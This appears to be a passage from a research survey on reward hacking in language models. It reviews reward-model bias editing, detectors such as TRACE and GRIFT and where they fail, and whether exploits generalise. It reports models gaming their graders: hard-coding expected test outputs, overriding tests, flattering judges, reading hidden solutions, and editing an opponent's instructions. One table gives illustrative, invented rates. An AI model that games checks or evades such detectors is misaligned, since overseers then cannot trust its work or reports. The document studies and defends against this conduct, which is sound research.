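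With $\lambda = 1$, moving the hidden state along $C$ no longer changes the score at all. The method sets the strength for each attribute so that the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs of responses stays within a set limit. For a new set of responses, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores.

The tests covered five reward models on three benchmarks in which style and quality often conflict. Applying only the top-ranked edit raised accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 percentage points on average. Combining up to four edits raised it by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points.

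The extra gain shows that one edit did not remove all of the bias, but it can't show how the biases interact without the accuracy after each edit alone. The labels are also approximate, because the internal measures had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the attributes themselves. An edit for length may therefore also remove some of the preference for confident wording.

Additive edits would not reveal interactions in the score either. If an investigator works out two corrections separately and subtracts both from $w$, their effects on any stored response add up exactly, because the hidden state stays the same. The interaction term is zero by construction, even if earlier layers raise the score for keywords or citations but raise it no further when a response has both.

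The edits changed what policies learned. Liu and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO against one of the reward models, before and after applying several edits to it together. Qwen3-4B's answers lengthened from 274 to 331 words under the original model but only to 285 under the edited one, where their quality was also rated slightly higher (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10). Llama 3.2 3B's answers lengthened from 301 to 318 words under the original but shortened to 291 under the edited model, with almost no difference in quality. Because the edited model combined several corrections, these results don't identify which bias had caused the extra length.

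### Measuring how early the answer is ready

The leaked answer is a good test case for evidence from inside the policy. A policy that copies it can still write a plausible derivation in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. TRACE, a method from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), uses the fact that exploiting a flaw often takes less work than solving the problem. It cuts the chain of thought off at several points, forces the policy to answer immediately, and records the average reward at each point.

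The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. A policy that earned nothing before 10% of its reasoning and the full reward from then on would score 0.9, while one that needed 90% would score 0.1. An output counts as a hack if its score exceeds the average for the policy before training.

To label the outputs independently, the team replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. They counted an output as a hack if the policy answered correctly with the correct leak but incorrectly with the false one. F1 scores penalise both missed hacks and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. On maths problems, TRACE scored close to 1, while a language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the language model scored below 0.1.

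TRACE detects an exploit but does not identify it. Two easy exploits can give the same score, and each policy in the experiments had only one exploit available. In a case study, the team used the scores to sort outputs into two groups and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model correctly identified the problem number. If the policy had used two exploits, both would probably have ended up in the high-scoring group, and the language model would have had to use the text to tell them apart.

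The method also misses exploits that take as much reasoning as honest work, and it works only if the policy produces some reasoning to truncate. In one setting, where the grader accepted any program containing the word "else", the smallest policy stopped reasoning altogether, so the team could not evaluate it.

The labelling test is more useful than the detector for telling exploits apart. An investigator who suspects two leaks in the prompt can change them separately and see which one the answer follows. But the test requires knowing about both leaks, and the detector doesn't.

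### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses more of the policy's internal information. For each output, its method, GRIFT, calculates how small sets of added weights in five layers would have to change to make that output more likely. It compresses these changes, called a gradient, into a fingerprint of 1,024 numbers. Outputs that call for similar changes get similar fingerprints, even if their wording differs.

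GRIFT then sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A language model reads 16 typical outputs from each group and decides which one contains the hacks. On logic puzzles and programming problems, the method had an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE. It also did better than grouping the policy's hidden states directly, for example scoring 0.77 compared with 0.65 on maths problems early in training.

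The group labels are less reliable than these figures suggest. In the programming task, the language model judged 94% to 100% of the outputs sampled from the "honest" group to be honest, but swapping the leaked answers showed that only 55% to 59% of the whole group was honest. GRIFT also fails when nearly every output is a hack. On the maths problems, its score fell to 0.16 when hacking passed 90%, because the method still tried to divide the outputs into two sizeable groups.

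With only two groups, GRIFT can detect hacking but can't tell one exploit from another. The fingerprints may contain more information, since a third group appeared late in training on the logic puzzles, although the paper does not identify the behaviour behind it. To test whether fingerprints can separate exploits, one could train a policy against a grader with two planted flaws, allow three or more groups, and check whether the groups match the exploits. Each flaw would need its own counterfactual test to provide the labels.

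Simpler methods look for a direction in the policy's hidden states, as in the work on judges. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) scores outputs using a single "shortcut" direction. This direction barely changed during reinforcement learning (cosine similarity of at least 0.99), so an investigator could build the detector before training and leave it unchanged. This detector, too, measures whether the policy is taking a shortcut but not which one.

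Beigi and colleagues looked for three directions in their coding model, one for judging whether a program is correct, one for predicting whether the tests will accept it, and one for reasoning about exploits. Removing all three reduced hacking and left most of the model's coding ability intact. During training, the model's written reasoning also began to separate correctness from passing the tests. In one example at step 40, the model treated an object that compares equal to anything as a valid solution. By step 140, it acknowledged that the object did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. None of the three directions is specific to one exploit, so it is unclear whether the policy has separate exploits at all.

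### Separate exploits or one general tendency

A policy may exploit flaws through separate narrow habits or through one general tendency. Re-scoring stored outputs works in either case, but predicting the next exploit depends on which it is. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy can come to rely less on any one loophole and respond more to whatever its grader makes easy to optimise.

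To distinguish separate habits from a general tendency, an investigator can open a new flaw that training never rewarded and see whether the policy uses it without further training. The policy has to be able to discover the flaw, for example from the grader's code or a hint in the prompt. The test therefore needs a second condition, which asks the policy to look for exploits, and a control policy trained with every flaw closed. These invented rates of use show why:

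| Trained policy | Trained policy, asked to look for exploits | Control policy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 2% | Training taught a tendency that extends to the new flaw |
| 2% | 25% | 2% | The policy can use the flaw but has no such tendency |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | The flaw may be too hard to find, so the test is uninformative |
| 20% | 25% | 20% | The tendency did not come from exploiting the earlier flaws |

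In a version of this test, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 types of exploit in programming tasks, then tested them on 13 other types. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in under 5%. The two models were similarly able to find exploits, so they differed mostly in their tendency to use them.

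This is good evidence that the answer depends on the model. But EleutherAI taught the exploits through worked examples instead of reinforcement learning, and the task descriptions contained hints about each flaw. A policy that found one exploit by chance during training might generalise less.

*Countdown-Code* provides some evidence from reinforcement learning. Its models learned to override the test in an arithmetic task, then used a different exploit on ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, where they hard-coded the expected answers to the visible tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of hacking rose from 3% before any training to 38% after it. The paper concludes that the models learned a general disposition to exploit imperfect rewards. A narrower explanation is that they learned to make tests pass by any means, which would cover both exploits but not, say, flattering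 a judge.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested transfer between less similar exploits. Training a model to game code raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

The paper's detectors transferred less well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a detector trained on sycophancy or excessive length scored 0.75 to 0.77 on the other, but detectors transferred to or from code gaming scored only 0.55 to 0.62. So one exploit can make another more common even though the two look quite different inside the model, and an investigator can't conclude that exploits are independent just because their internal signatures differ.

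The clearest example of a general tendency is a model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built to have one, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited biases that its training had never reinforced. These extra exploits could have been predicted from a tendency to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, but not from a list of the rewarded exploits.

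Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found the objective using behavioural tests, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective. The experiment shows that such a tendency is possible and that auditors can discover it, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. The large Anthropic model that Qi, Wright and colleagues trained is closer to an ordinary case, and its hacking also spread to new settings.

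Access to a model's internals probably matters most when the model's reasoning leaves out the real cause of its behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent tried to identify biases that researchers had planted in models. When the agent could only question a model, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the model's reasoning openly used the bias.

There is also evidence against a tendency so general that it would show up everywhere. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave 12 models text games with planted opportunities to cheat. A model could read a hidden solution or exploit a bug in the game. In two-player games, it could read or edit its opponent's instructions. The table shows how often five of the models did each of these:

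| Model | Hidden solution | Bug in the game | Read instructions | Edit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Across all 12 models, the rates of reading hidden solutions and exploiting bugs have a correlation of about 0.01. If each model had a single tendency to cheat that applied equally to all opportunities, models that read solutions more often should also have exploited more bugs. But some models may have failed to find a particular file, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model could trigger a bug by accident. The games test models after training, so they can't show how exploiting one flaw during training affects the use of another.

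These results suggest that a policy's tendency to exploit flaws extends to some new flaws but not others, and that models differ widely in this. An investigator should therefore give the policy several different kinds of new flaws to exploit, including some that closely resemble the rewarded one. For example, a policy that learned to override tests and then also stores test answers may still not flatter a judge that rewards flattery.
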